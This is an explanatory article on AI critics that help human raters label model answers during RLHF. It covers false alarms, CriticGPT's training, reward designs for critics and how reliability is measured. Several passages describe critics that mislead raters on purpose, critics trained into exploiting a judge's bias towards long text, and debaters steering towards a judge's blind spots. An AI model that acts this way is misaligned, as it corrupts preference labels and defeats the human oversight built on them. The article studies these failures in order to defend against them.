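# Misleading critiques and how AI-assisted raters respond to a wrong critic

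## How an AI critic assists a human rater, and the ways a critique can be wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. The model being trained, called the policy, produces two or more answers to the same question. A person, called the rater, picks the best one, and the recorded choice is called a preference label. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on many of these labels so that it can score new answers roughly as raters would. They then adjust the policy to produce answers that score higher. If raters regularly get something wrong, the reward model learns the error, and the policy learns to produce answers that score well because of it.

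Raters sometimes miss errors. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had paid online participants judge whether single sentences from Google's Gemini models were accurate. The participants could search the web, and they were right 75.1% of the time. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), ChatGPT's mistakes became subtler and harder for trainers to spot as it became more accurate.

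One remedy is to give the rater a critic, another model that reads the question and the answer and writes a critique. In the critique, the model claims that the answer has one or more particular flaws, and sometimes ends with a verdict, which is an overall judgement such as "incorrect" or a score. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists such "rater assistants" among the methods of scalable oversight, the problem of rewarding AI systems correctly when people cannot efficiently judge what the systems do. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) based the idea on the assumption that verifying a bug in code is easier than finding one. They tested the idea on summaries whose writers had deliberately included a hard-to-detect flaw. Raters found the flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when they also saw model-written critiques.

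### Forms of assistance

Critics reach raters in several formats, and the format affects how easily a wrong claim gets through.

Saunders and colleagues showed raters a list of up to eight distinct critiques of each summary, ranked by the model's helpfulness score, which appeared beside each one. Raters could click a critique to copy it into their own review and then edit it, but they edited only 15.3% of the ones they copied. Because the model wrote critiques even of perfect summaries, a long list did not mean the summary was bad.

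McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) built CriticGPT, OpenAI's code critic. In their paper, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, raters opened a review form pre-filled with the critic's comments. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added new ones. A false claim in a pre-filled review stays there unless the rater removes it, whereas one in a list enters the review only if the rater picks it.

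A critic can also give a verdict with a confidence level. Jain and colleagues sampled their fact-checking model fifty times per sentence, took the most common rating as its verdict, and used the share of valid samples that agreed as its confidence, which raters saw in a form such as "low (65%)". Raters may start from a number like this, and if it pulls their final judgement towards it, the effect is called anchoring. The researchers also tried showing raters only evidence, which consisted of the model's search results and verbatim quotations from web pages, without its reasoning or rating. Evidence can also mislead if the model picks a bad source or leaves out the relevant one, but the rater has to draw the conclusion.

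### Eight cases

A critic can claim a flaw that the answer does not have, which is a false alarm, or fail to report a real one, which is a missed flaw. Precision is the share of the critic's claims that are true, and recall is the share of real flaws that it reports. Suppose an answer has four flaws and the critic makes five claims, three of which each describe a different real flaw. The other two claims are false alarms, so its precision is three in five. It misses one flaw, so its recall is three in four.

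The outcome then depends on the rater. In the table, "follows" means the rater marks the answer down when the critic reports a flaw and accepts the answer when the critic reports none.

| Answer | Critic | Rater | Rater's judgement | What assistance did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | Raises the flaw | Follows | Right | **Repaired** an error, if the rater alone would have missed the flaw |
| Flawed | Raises the flaw | Does not follow | Wrong | Nothing (under-reliance) |
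| Flawed | Silent | Follows | Wrong | **Created** an error, if the rater alone would have found the flaw |
| Flawed | Silent | Does not follow | Right | Nothing |
| Sound | Raises a flaw | Follows | Wrong | **Created** an error, if the rater alone would have accepted the answer |
| Sound | Raises a flaw | Does not follow | Right | Nothing, apart from the time spent checking |
| Sound | Silent | Follows | Right | **Repaired** an error, if the rater alone would have seen a flaw that was not there |
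| Sound | Silent | Does not follow | Wrong | Nothing (under-reliance) |

Over-reliance is following the critic when it is wrong, if the rater would have judged correctly unassisted. A rater who accepts a bad answer that the critic failed to flag has not over-relied if they would have accepted it anyway. Jain and colleagues therefore took the sentences that their assistant had rated wrongly and compared assisted raters' errors on them with those of an unassisted group. Under-reliance is rejecting the critic when it is right. Measuring it needs no such comparison, so they counted the wrong ratings that raters gave when the assistant had the right one.

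The table leaves out one case, in which the answer is flawed but the critic objects to a part that is fine. The rater marks the answer down, so the judgement is right by luck, but the review gives a false reason.

When a rater lowers a score after reading a critique, the change alone can't show whether the critique corrected a mistake or caused one. McAleese and colleagues ran a version of CriticGPT over ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had marked "flawless". Where the critic reported a problem, raters who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second rater judged "flawless" answers similarly poor only 6% of the time. The gap is large, but the 24% figure covers only answers the critic had flagged, and the only evidence that the flaws were real is the agreement of raters who had just read about them.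 Some of the 24% could be sound answers that raters marked down because the critique was wrong. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing a critic's hallucinated problems.

Saunders and colleagues raised the same worry about their own experiment, so they asked the writers of the misleading summaries to judge whether each critique was valid. The writers accepted similar shares of the critiques from assisted and unassisted raters, 71% and 73%. But assisted raters submitted more critiques. Valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and these figures imply that invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to about 0.39.

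How often each case comes up depends on the critic. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested twelve language models that reviewed hardware code (descriptions of digital circuits) and accepted or rejected each module, with no human rater involved. Together, the models rejected correct modules 325 times and missed bugs 59 times. Eleven of them missed at most 3.5% of bugs but rejected between 2% and 59% of correct modules. With critics like these, the more common danger for a rater would be a confident objection to a sound answer.

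### Mistaken, biased and deceptive critics

Wrong critics differ in where their errors fall, and a defence that works against one pattern can be useless against another.

A mistaken critic makes scattered errors, such as misreading a line or forgetting a condition, and would probably not make the same error on a second attempt. The natural defence is to get several critiques of the same answer. If each critic raises a false alarm on one sound answer in five, the critics err independently, and the rater goes with the majority, the false alarm rate drops to about 10% with three critics and about 6% with five.

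Independence is a strong assumption, though. When Jain and colleagues took a majority vote of their unassisted human raters, with about 5.5 ratings per sentence, accuracy rose from 75.1% to 80.6%. If five raters were each right 75% of the time and their errors were unrelated, a majority vote would be right about 90% of the time. The raters must have made many of their errors on the same sentences.

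A biased critic has errors tied to a feature of the answer, such as its length, its style or the programming library it uses. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) sorts the reasons models give for rejecting correct code, and one is treating efficiency as a hard requirement when the task never mentions it. A critic with that habit would raise the same objection to plain, slow, correct code however many times it was asked. A reward model can then learn this consistent pattern from the labels. McAleese and colleagues give this as one reason that catching more bugs might not lead to a better policy, since critics may remove some human biases but introduce new ones. An AISI post, *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, says that a protocol can overcome noise in human judgments by sampling enough, but has to ask different questions where the judge is systematically wrong.

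Developers who have a biased critic need to find the feature that biases it. They can show the critic pairs of sound answers that differ only in one feature, such as length, and compare the false alarm rates. They can also add a second critic whose errors have different causes, though this is difficult. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that shared weights, data and training processes may make the outputs of AI systems more correlated than those of people.

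A deceptive critic makes errors chosen to mislead. It makes false claims where the rater is likely to believe them and stays silent about flaws the rater is unlikely to find. A good average score is weak protection against this, because the critic can be accurate everywhere else. The AISI post describes a version of this problem in debate, where AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Even if the judge is wrong on only a small fraction of ordinary questions, trained debaters may steer towards a strange set of questions, most of which fall inside that fraction.

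A critic that starts out merely mistaken can be trained into the deceptive pattern without any intent. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, rewarded a critic for the share of a weaker AI judge's votes that went against the answer. In early runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every prompt by exploiting the judge's bias towards long text. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes the general mechanism, in which optimisation pressure concentrates the remaining mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

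Raters can guard against a misleading critique by checking any claim that would change their judgement against something the critic does not control, such as the source text, a test run or an opposing critic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairings of a stronger AI debater with a weaker AI judge, and adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three. In the other two, the judge verified far less after seeing the critic's text, and treated the critic's disagreement as testimony to summarise. The critic in those two pairings was also no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the drop in checking may not fully explain why the verdicts did not improve.

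Experimenters use a different method to study each end of this range. In one, they insert a planted error, which is a wrong critique or score, to see whether raters catch it. In the other, called consultancy, a single assistant argues to a judge for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time.

### An invented bug

Suppose the question asks for a Python function that takes a list of numbers and a whole number k, between 1 and the length of the list, and returns the sum of every run of k neighbouring numbers. The policy answers:

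```python
def window_sums(numbers, k):
    return [sum(numbers[i:i + k])
            for i in range(len(numbers) - k + 1)]
```

The function is correct. For the list 4, 1, 3, 2, 6 and k = 2 it returns 5, 4, 5, 8. A critic writes:

> The loop has an off-by-one error. It runs up to `len(numbers) - k + 1`, so the last window starts one place too late. With five numbers and k = 2, that window covers the fifth number and a sixth that does not exist. `range(len(numbers) - k)` would fix this. The function also returns meaningless zeros when k is 0.

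The critique quotes a real line, gives a concrete case and proposes a fix. To reject the first claim, the rater has to know that Python's `range` stops before the number it is given. With five numbers and k = 2, the expression comes to 4, so `i` takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3. Python counts positions from 0, so the last window correctly covers positions 3 and 4, the fourth and fifth numbers. The rater should then try the proposed fix on the same list, where it returns 5, 4, 5 and leaves out the final sum. A rater who trusts the critique would mark down a working function and might well prefer a broken one.

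The second claim needs a different check. The function does return zeros when k is 0, so running the code would appear to confirm the critic. The rater has to check the question, which rules out that input.

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* has one category for claims of boundary errors that do not exist and another for requirements that the model has added itself. Misreading is also common. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), misunderstood statements account for 19% of the cases in which models wrongly rejected correct functions.

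The example also shows where the assumption that verifying a bug is easier than finding one can fail. The assumption is plausible for a real bug, since the rater can look where the critique points. But to dismiss an invented bug, the rater has to establish that the code there is right, which can take as much knowledge as writing it. McAleese and colleagues print a critique of a short encryption function and note that at least one of its comments is a hallucinated bug. One comment concerns a library's namespace and another an authentication tag, and a rater who does not know the library could not tell from the wording which to believe.

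Experts have to do the same work. In May 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received a report on their code from Anthropic's Mythos model that listed five "confirmed" security vulnerabilities. The project's lead developer recounts in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that the security team spent several hours on the list and concluded that only one was a vulnerability. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were false alarms about shortcomings that curl's documentation already describes, much like the complaint about k = 0.

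His later post *ignore the slop* reports that made-up submissions have practically stopped since spring 2026. Submissions to curl are now typically accurate, though hundreds of lines long, and often include a reproducer, which is code or input that triggers the problem. Asking for one would have settled the off-by-one claim above, because no permitted input makes that function return a wrong sum.

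## Why critics report flaws that are not there

One cause of false alarms is an instruction to find fault. Saunders and colleagues gave their critic such an instruction, and it wrote critiques even of perfect summaries. They used two separate scores to judge whether anything was wrong. The critiqueability score estimates whether an answer contains any flaw, so developers can use it to decide whether to request a critique. The helpfulness score estimates whether a finished critique is valid and useful, so they can use it to discard bad ones. Each score is the model's probability of answering "Yes" divided by its combined probability of answering "Yes" or "No".

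These filters are less independent than they look, because the same model wrote the critiques and produced both scores. A model that misreads a sentence may write a false critique of it and then rate that critique as valid.

An ordinary prompt can have a similar effect. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, five models judged whether code met a written requirement, under three prompts. The shortest asked only for "yes" or "no", the next also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for an explanation and corrected code if the answer was "no". On HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python problems, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of correct solutions under the shortest prompt, 58.5% when it had to explain, and 73.2% under the longest. It also became better at rejecting buggy code, but on MBPP, a larger benchmark, this gain was far smaller than the rise in wrong rejections. The longest prompt reduced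 its wrong acceptances from 19 to almost none and raised its wrong rejections from 184 to 451.

The prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, so mistakes in the written explanation probably didn't cause the extra rejections. Being asked to explain seems to have made GPT-4o stricter. Other models reacted less. Gemini 2.0 Flash's rejection rate for correct solutions rose from 25.6% with the shortest prompt to 34.1% with the longest, and Mistral Small rejected slightly fewer correct solutions when it had to explain. A critic that assists raters can't just use the shortest prompt, because raters need to know what the objection is. But developers could ask for the verdict alone first and request a critique only if the verdict is negative, much as the critiqueability score allows.

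Training data can also teach a critic to always comment. Most training sets for code-review models come from real software projects, and each example pairs a code change with a reviewer's comment, so none shows a reviewer approving a change without comment. *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments* (2026) argues that such data teaches models to reproduce the surface form of comments, but not to judge when feedback is appropriate.

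### Training on mostly flawed answers

A critic that is allowed to call an answer correct may still learn to call every answer wrong. In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to write a critique of a mathematical solution and end with "True" or "False". Their training data contained more wrong solutions than right ones, and when they didn't correct this imbalance, the model tended to answer "False" to everything. If 80% of the solutions are wrong, a model that always answers "False" is right 80% of the time without checking any mathematics. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) describes a related weakness, in which models that check images against prompts can earn a high reward for their verdicts by guessing.

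Yang and colleagues fixed the problem by sampling equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. That removes the reward for rejecting everything, but the mix may still be different when the critic is used. Suppose the critic catches 90% of flawed answers and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones. If half of the answers are flawed, 90% of its rejections are right. If the policy improves until only 10% of answers are flawed, half of the same critic's rejections are false alarms.

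Some developers deliberately train critics on flawed answers. For simple synthetic tasks such as adding six-digit numbers, Saunders and colleagues trained their critic on 50,000 example critiques, all of wrong answers. Most of the training data for OpenAI's CriticGPT was code that people had broken on purpose.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues wanted a method that would work on tasks with no answer key, where people have to judge whether a critique is good. They expected contractors to struggle to judge critiques of ordinary ChatGPT answers. A contractor might be unable to check an obscure claim, or might not notice that a critique had missed something important. But a contractor who had put a bug in the code would know at least one thing that a good critique should mention.

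Contractors therefore began by editing subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and explaining each one as if they had found it in a code review. OpenAI gave them access to a critic model and asked them to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. This requirement was not strictly enforced, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find. OpenAI updated the critic twice during data collection, so contractors wrote many of the bugs to get past an early version of CriticGPT.

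The same contractor then compared four critiques of the broken code, three written by models and one made from the contractor's own bug descriptions. They rated on scales from 1 to 7 whether each critique caught the inserted bug, whether it missed any severe problem, and whether it contained a nitpick or a "fake problem". They also rated its concision and its overall quality relative to the others. The instructions were to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise.

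OpenAI next trained a reward model on these comparisons and ChatGPT's preference data to predict the overall rankings. Finally, it trained the critic against this reward model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

This process discouraged false alarms somewhat. CriticGPT produced far fewer hallucinated bugs and nitpicks than ChatGPT did when prompted to write critiques, but its rate was still much higher than that of human reviewers. One likely reason is that contractors could easily tell whether a critique had found the inserted bug but had no comparable reference for checking its other claims. Raters agreed considerably more about whether a critique included the known bug than about whether it contained nitpicks. The reward therefore probably measured recall better than precision. An invented bug that the contractor could not refute might not lower the critic's reward,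 and might even make its review look more thorough.

The team also tried training critics only on code without inserted bugs. In automated evaluations, these critics did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect that raters agreed less when they had no known bug to refer to, and that this produced a worse reward model. Training on a larger share of natural code would have shown the critic sound answers more often, but it also made the critiques harder to judge.

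Even expert raters find critiques hard to judge. Maja Trębacz worked on CriticGPT and later on OpenAI's code reviewer. In her talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, she says that OpenAI hired very experienced engineers to evaluate review comments, and that they still found it very hard to judge comments on code they did not maintain. She had also dismissed comments on her own old code, then discovered after an hour's work that the model was right. When raters make such errors, the reward penalizes true claims as well as missing false ones.

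An incomplete reference list of known issues has the same problem. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) reports that people who repeatedly searched the same 50 pull requests (proposed code changes) kept finding real issues that earlier searches had missed. If a developer's reward treats every claim outside the list as false, the critic loses reward for reporting some real issues.

### Longer critiques and the trade-off

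McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to contain a hallucination or a nitpick. This is partly because each additional claim is another chance for error. If each claim has an independent 10% chance of being false, a critique with two claims has a 19% chance of containing at least one false claim, and one with five has a 41% chance.

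After reinforcement learning, CriticGPT made fewer claims, with higher precision and lower recall. On bugs that occurred naturally in ChatGPT's code, its critiques could be less comprehensive than those of the ChatGPT baseline, which was also trained with more compute. The team developed a search procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search to make the critiques longer without retraining the model.

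A CriticGPT critique consists of highlighted passages from the answer, each followed by a comment. The search works as follows:

1. It adds the marker that opens a highlight, which forces the model to pick a passage and comment on it, and samples four continuations.
2. It keeps the two with the highest reward-model scores.
3. It removes the end of each of these two critiques, adds another highlight marker, and samples four continuations of each.
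4. It repeats the selection and extension until it has completed four rounds.

The first round produces 4 critiques and each of the other three produces 8, for a total of 28 samples per input. From all 28, the search picks the critique with the highest value of

> reward-model score + length modifier × number of highlights

Suppose one critique has two highlights and a reward-model score of 1.0, while another has five highlights and a score of 0.4. With a length modifier of 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, and the search picks the shorter critique. With a modifier of 0.3, they are 1.6 and 1.9, and it picks the longer one. The modifier is a bonus for each highlight, so the search prefers a longer critique whenever each added highlight lowers the reward-model score by less than the modifier, on average.

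OpenAI tried four values of the modifier, which produced CriticGPT critiques averaging two, three, four and five highlights. The standard version averaged four highlights. Settings that made critiques more comprehensive also produced more spurious claims. When the team applied the same search to ChatGPT, its critiques became more comprehensive but never reached high precision. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT achieved a better trade-off than the models did at any setting.

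The search still pushes the critic to find fault because every candidate starts with a forced highlight. Developers would need a separate filter to let the search return nothing for a sound answer. The search also relies on the reward model, so it can still select a convincing false claim that raters would have accepted.

McAleese and colleagues write that they "do not currently know what balance is optimal" for annotators in an RLHF pipeline. To find out, they would have had to collect a set of preference labels at each balance and train a policy on each set, which they considered prohibitively expensive.

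### Rewards from checkable outcomes

When there is an answer key, developers can reward the critic without asking a person to judge the critique. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) had one model answer a mathematics question, a critic comment on the answer, and the first model revise it. They tried three rewards for the critic. The first depended only on whether the revised answer was correct, and the second on its improvement over the original. The third gave 1 point when a wrong answer became right, 0.2 when a right answer stayed right, and nothing when the revised answer was wrong.

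None of these rewards worked well. With the first two, the critic became too cautious: it spoiled fewer right answers but corrected few wrong ones. These two rewards create much the same incentives, because subtracting the original answer's score does not change which critique of that answer scores highest. With the third, the critic corrected more wrong answers but kept spoiling right ones, partly because a rescue is worth five times as many points as a right answer left alone. If an objection is as likely to rescue a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, and the answer stands when the critic does not object, the critic gets more points on average by objecting unless it is more than 83% sure that the answer is right.

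All three rewards also fail to penalize a false alarm that the answering model ignores, because the final answer is still right. Xi and colleagues therefore trained the critic in two stages. The first rewarded verdicts that matched the answer key, and the second kept that reward and added the one for successful revisions. During the first stage, the critic's verdicts became more accurate on both right and wrong answers.

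A critic can give false reasons for a correct verdict. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to list the problems in a mathematical proof and give the proof a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The reward was 1 minus the distance between the verifier's score and an expert's. If a proof deserved 0, the verifier could earn full reward by inventing a problem and scoring the proof 0.

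The researchers then trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the reported problems existed and justified the score. They trained it on mathematicians' ratings of the verifier's analyses. The verifier's reward became the accuracy of its score multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating of its analysis, so an analysis rated 0 earned nothing. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. The result is promising, but the researchers used the same meta-verifier to compute the reward and to measure the improvement, so some of the gain could come from analyses that suit the meta-verifier without being more accurate.

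In the last two rounds of training, a fully automatic process replaced human labelling. An objection to a proof counted only if most meta-verification attempts confirmed it. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgements. They consider reviewing reported problems easier than finding them, but this assumption can fail when a critic invents a bug.

### Penalties for false claims

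Developers can also penalise false claims directly. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this for a monitor, a model that reads the record of an AI agent's actions and reports deception. A second model, the verifier, is meant to give the monitor +1 for a correct accusation, 0 for correctly reporting nothing, and −1 for a fabricated accusation or a missed deception. Monitoring an agent differs from criticising an answer for a rater, but the reward could work for either task.

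Even this rule favours accusation. Suppose the monitor estimates that deception has probability *p* and that it would describe any real deception correctly. An accusation scores 2*p* − 1 on average and silence scores −*p*, so accusing scores higher whenever *p* is above one third. A monitor that followed the rule perfectly would therefore raise some alarms that were more likely false than true by its own estimate. Developers who want fewer of these alarms could increase the penalty for fabrication. With a penalty of 3, accusing would score higher only when *p* is above 60%.

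The penalty also depends on the verifier recognising a false claim. Li and colleagues required the monitor to cite the behaviour and the evidence separately, and used exact text matching to check that both appeared in the record. The verifier then judged whether the evidence supported the accusation. Without text matching, the verifier approved 50.6% of the claims it should have rejected, compared with 1.9% under the full design. Text matching takes little compute and removes invented quotations, but a critic can still misread a real one. The false off-by-one claim about `window_sums` quoted a real line of code and would have passed the text-matching check.

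Open-ended writing may have neither an answer key nor a record to match. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) uses a judge to reward critiques that target a real weakness, that the writing model uses, and that improve the intended aspect of the writing. The judge replaces the contractor in deciding whether the weakness is real, and can make the same mistakes.

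A length penalty is easier to apply but less precise. *Sphinx* (2026) trains a pull request review model by checking its comments against a list of points. Longer comments tend to cover more of the list, so a multiplier reduces the reward when comments are too long. This limits the advantage of making many claims, but a short false claim gets no extra penalty.

### Code reviewers tuned for precision

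OpenAI's later code reviewer, part of its Codex coding system, reflects a different choice about the trade-off. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, deliberately gave up some recall for precision because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They want a comment to appear only if its expected benefit is positive:

> P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

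If a real bug would lose 10 units of value, checking a comment uses up 1, and a false alarm loses another 2, the comment is worth making when it has more than a 25% chance of being right. If the bug would lose only 4 units, the threshold rises to 50%. The best balance between catching bugs and avoiding false alarms therefore depends on how serious the bugs are. OpenAI lets developers adjust this balance with instructions that range from reporting only the most certain, critical issues to sharing as many findings as possible.

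Such instructions reduce one kind of error but increase another, whereas better information can reduce both. When the team gave GPT-5 access to the whole code repository and let it run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the proposed change. Training specifically for code review improved the results further. A reviewer can still misjudge what a developer intended, because the repository does not always record it.

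Trębacz and colleagues prefer a different balance for automated checks that train a code-writing model. They want these checks to catch as many errors as possible, even if that makes them over-sensitive, and the checks can use extra information about the task. A critic for human raters falls between the two uses. Its critiques influence training, but a person has to read and check them, and a false alarm that gets past that person can become a wrong preference label. The formula could apply here too, but someone would first have to estimate how much harm a wrong label does.

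OpenAI's deployment figures give only indirect evidence of precision. Authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and more than 80% of reactions to comments were positive. An author may put off acting on a correct comment or change working code because of a wrong one, and people who react to comments may not be typical of those who read them.

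## Measuring a critic's reliability before raters rely on it

OpenAI's deployment figures could only hint at how often its code reviewer was right. To measure this directly, a developer needs ground truth, which is a record of which answers really are flawed and where. The developer runs the critic on those answers, some of which must be sound, and calculates the precision and recall introduced earlier, along with a false-alarm rate:

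> precision = true claims ÷ all claims the critic makes
>
> recall = real flaws the critic reports ÷ all real flaws
>
> false-alarm rate = sound answers in which the critic reports a flaw ÷ all sound answers

Precision and recall also apply to a critic's verdicts. Precision is the share of rejected answers that are flawed, and recall is the share of flawed answers that the critic rejects.

### The share of flawed answers

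Suppose a critic rejects 80% of flawed answers and 20% of sound ones. As with the improving policy described earlier, how far a rater should trust a rejection depends on how many of the answers are flawed. For 1,000 answers, the counts are:

| | Half the answers are flawed | A tenth are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers rejected | 400 of 500 | 80 of 100 |
| Sound answers rejected | 100 of 500 | 180 of 900 |
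| Rejections that are right | 80% | 31% |
| Acceptances that are right | 80% | 97% |

If *b* is the share of flawed answers, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

> precision = *r* × *b* ÷ (*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

When only a tenth of the answers are flawed, better recall barely helps. A critic that caught every flawed answer but still had a 20% false-alarm rate would be right in only 36% of its rejections. To get back to 80%, the critic in the table would need a false-alarm rate of about 2%.

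A precision figure from a test set where half the answers are flawed is too high for a policy that is usually right. Developers can measure recall and the false-alarm rate, then combine them with the policy's actual error rate to calculate precision. This assumes that the two rates stay the same, but a better policy's remaining flaws may be harder to find.

### Claims, verdicts and reasons

Scoring each claim requires a rule for when it matches a known flaw. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had language models mark errors in short generated texts such as weather forecasts, and measured matches by counting the characters that each marked passage shared with a passage marked by a human. Precision and recall based on these counts give no credit for leaving a sound text alone, so the researchers added a score for texts in which the model or the human marked nothing.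 The score is 1 ÷ (1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of passages the other marked. On a sound text, a model that marks nothing scores 1, and a model with one false alarm scores 0.5.

Scoring only the verdict is simpler, but it misses invented flaws, because a critique that reports one real bug and four invented ones can still reach the right verdict. True claims can also mislead if they are minor. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) includes an objection to approval voting, a system in which people vote for as many candidates as they like. On scales from 0 to 1, four experts rated the objection's correctness between 0.96 and 1, but its overall quality between 0.27 and 0.35. A claim-by-claim score would count the objection as a success, but a rater who rejected the whole argument because of it would be overreacting.

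A critic can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests for this with 3,400 step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. The critic has to name the earliest wrong step or conclude that every step is right, and it gets no credit for rejecting a flawed solution if it names a different step. *MMPCBench* (2026), which tests whether models notice flawed inputs, scores detection first and then rates the diagnosis of each detected flaw. Kasner and colleagues checked marks and reasons separately in a sample of 216 model annotations, and judged 49.5% of the marks and 50.5% of the reasons correct. In a few cases the model marked a passage as an error and then explained that it was fine.

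Researchers often combine two rates into an F1 score, a kind of average (the harmonic mean) that is low if either rate is low, but they differ in which rates they use. In ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues use accuracy on flawed answers and accuracy on sound ones, so a critic that accepts or rejects everything scores zero. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) does the same. Kasner and colleagues use precision and recall. The critic in the table above has an F1 of 80% by the ProcessBench method whatever the share of flawed answers, but its F1 based on precision and recall falls from 80% to 44% when only a tenth of the answers are flawed.

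### Where the ground truth comes from

Inserted flaws, such as the bugs that contractors wrote for CriticGPT, let developers test a critic on errors they already know about. McAleese and colleagues found that these bugs were more severe than the ones people had caught in ChatGPT's ordinary code, and harder for people to spot. CriticGPT, which had trained mostly on inserted bugs, learned not to report many types of error that were rare among those bugs. Its recall on inserted bugs is therefore a poor guide to its recall on natural ones.

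Developers who insert flaws into answers can also test for false alarms if they keep the originals. *RPCBench* (2026) similarly uses 400 pairs of requests to a recommendation system, where the two requests in a pair differ only in one faulty premise. Across eleven models, 49.45% of responses to the faulty requests detected the problem, and only 24 of 4,400 responses to the sound ones (0.55%) raised a false alarm. But the models were responding to users, not reviewing answers for a rater, and the experiments with code-review prompts showed that asking a model to explain its verdict can be enough to raise its false-alarm rate.

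Naturally occurring flaws are closer to what raters see, but a test can include only the ones that somebody found. McAleese and colleagues took theirs from answers that a rater had already scored low and faulted for a clear problem. Such a set lacks the flaws that raters usually overlook, which are the ones they most need help finding. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, introduce DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 long reasoning traces written by models. To save annotators' time, they used automatic checks to choose traces that probably contained errors. DeltaBench can therefore be used to measure how often a critic objects to a sound section of a trace, but not how often it objects to an answer that is sound throughout.

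With an answer key, developers can label thousands of answers with little effort, but a solution can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. Zheng and colleagues had experts check solutions with the right final answer. The experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of those for GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and 51.8% of those for Omni-MATH, a set of Olympiad-level problems. A developer who treated all of these solutions as sound would record a false alarm each time the critic correctly pointed out a wrong step.

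*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) found that later models still reached correct answers through unsound reasoning. This happened in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates are probably higher than usual, because the researchers chose 32 questions that a weaker model had solved only through unsound reasoning.

The answer key can also be wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that specialists who reviewed 56 challenges from CritPt, a physics benchmark, found errors in 21 of them but only five errors by the model they were testing.

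For code, a test suite can take the place of an answer key. McAleese and colleagues gave contractors pairs of solutions to hard programming problems, one that passed the tests and one that failed, with a critique of each. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the right one and could not run the code. The critiques did not significantly help them choose. The researchers had sampled many solutions to each problem to find pairs that were hard for the contractors, and the critic could not spot the bugs in the failing solutions. The critic was an early version that wrote only one critique per solution, so the result may not apply to later critics.

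In a few artificial tasks, a program can check the critique as well as the answer. In the addition task used by Saunders and colleagues, a critique names a wrong digit in the sum and gives the correct one. In another task, the answer must satisfy a list of logical conditions, and the critique names one that the answer breaks. Checking by program removes human error from the labels, but raters rarely judge answers this simple.

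Expert panels can label more realistic answers, but they lose some of the hard cases. Zheng and colleagues hired annotators with doctoral-level mathematics and gave each solution to three of them. If the three disagreed, the team added experts, up to a total of five, until three gave the same label. They discarded about 30% of solutions because no three agreed. Among the Omni-MATH solutions that remained, the original three had agreed on 47.8% of the flawed ones and 80.1% of the sound ones. The discarded solutions were probably harder to judge, and critics might have done worse on them.

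Less expert annotators make weaker references. Kasner and colleagues used crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying test. When they checked 108 of the crowdworkers' annotations, they judged only 45.3% correct, a slightly lower share than for the models' annotations. The model annotations they judged correct had only 24% character overlap with human annotations of the same category. Using the human annotations as the reference would have counted many true claims as false, as incomplete lists of known code issues do.

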